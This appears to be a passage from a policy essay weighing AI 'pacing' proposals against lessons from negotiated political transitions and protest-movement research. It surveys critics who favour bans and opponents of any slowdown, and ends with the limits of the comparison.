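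The four cases can't show how often any of these problems destroys a settlement. Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that picking cases by their outcome can make an ordinary feature look like a cause. The settlements in Spain and Poland also excluded some groups, and in Poland one side's supporters also deserted it. Spain would probably be counted as a failure if the 1981 coup had succeeded. Another reason for caution is that Przeworski's statistical analysis predicted only two of the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990, even using every economic, political and cultural variable he could find.

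### Whether radicals help moderates

In Przeworski's two routes to a deal, radicals can help either by becoming less radical or by being frightening enough to push moderates and reformers together. Research on protest movements also offers some evidence for both.

Herbert Haines (1984) found that outside donors gave more money to moderate American civil rights groups as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones in two online experiments with 2,772 people, using fictional or simplified descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed more reasonable. Radical demands alone did not increase support for the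 moderates.

Violence may still reduce support for the whole movement. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, whereas nonviolent protests had helped the Democrats. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied large nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found no general benefit from an armed movement alongside them, and some evidence that it reduced participation in the nonviolent campaign.

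These results are compatible, because a moderate group can become more popular while its cause loses. They suggest that demanding an AI ban will not by itself make pacing look reasonable. People who want a ban could still help by making a harsher law seem likely.

### Opposition to pacing from both sides

In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, it would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams. Sanders says that when you are racing towards a cliff, you brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Like the 2025 pause on virus research, the AI pause could drag on just because the rules are late.

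Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, considers Amodei's waiting periods too short and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do later, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection to checkpoints is serious, but it is weaker against a fixed waiting period, which does not require anyone to judge the model.

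Bullock agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. He suggests drafting the law Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it. That would test whether Amodei can get his own side, which now includes outside shareholders, to back such a law. thezvi calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" but supports independent audits of its risk assessments and agrees with Amodei about liability. Some people who want much more than pacing would therefore accept parts of it as a start.

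Opponents of any slowdown have more influence in the White House. The partisan site Freedom Bunker reports that President Trump dismissed pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel. Sacks, who also alleged regulatory capture, said that if Amodei really believes AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by making emergency orders expire, although Amodei's essay came too late to influence it.

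Competition also gives opponents an argument. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay. Chinese developers published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. These releases broke no commitments, because nobody had asked Google or the Chinese developers to sign any. But a company that slows down while its rivals keep releasing models will find it harder to keep its investors' support. Anthropic also released models, and its research product chief, Dianne Penn, said, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

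Both sets of critics distrust whoever would decide that a model is safe. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies will capture the regulator. Le Pogam shares that fear and also worries about the regulator's own power. Evaluators who can publish without a company's permission would partly address both concerns.

The critics could also defeat a pacing law together without agreeing on anything else, as public health campaigners and tobacco companies did to the 1997 settlement. Even with every Democrat's support, a bill would need four Republican senators to end debate. If five Democrats rejected it as too weak, it would need nine Republicans. Its sponsors would then have to weaken it further to attract them, which could drive away more Democrats.

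### Limits of the comparison

The negotiators Przeworski describes belong to separate camps, whereas Amodei is both a reformer and the head of a company he wants to restrain. Ban supporters have never accepted him as their representative, so he cannot promise that they will stop campaigning in return for a law. They don't need to stop, since a democracy can pass a moderate law and keep debating a stricter one. Opponents of pacing are also not spoilers in Stedman's sense, because they use votes and lobbying, and there is no settlement yet for them to wreck.

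Unlike civil-war factions, American companies also have a government strong enough to enforce a deal between them. The present administration does not want to use that power to slow them down, but a later one might. No outside power is strong enough to punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement between them, so Walter's main remedy is unavailable there.

Spain's king could order rebellious officers back to barracks because most of the army still obeyed him. There might be nobody with that power over a developer or government that broke an AI agreement and gained a decisive lead.
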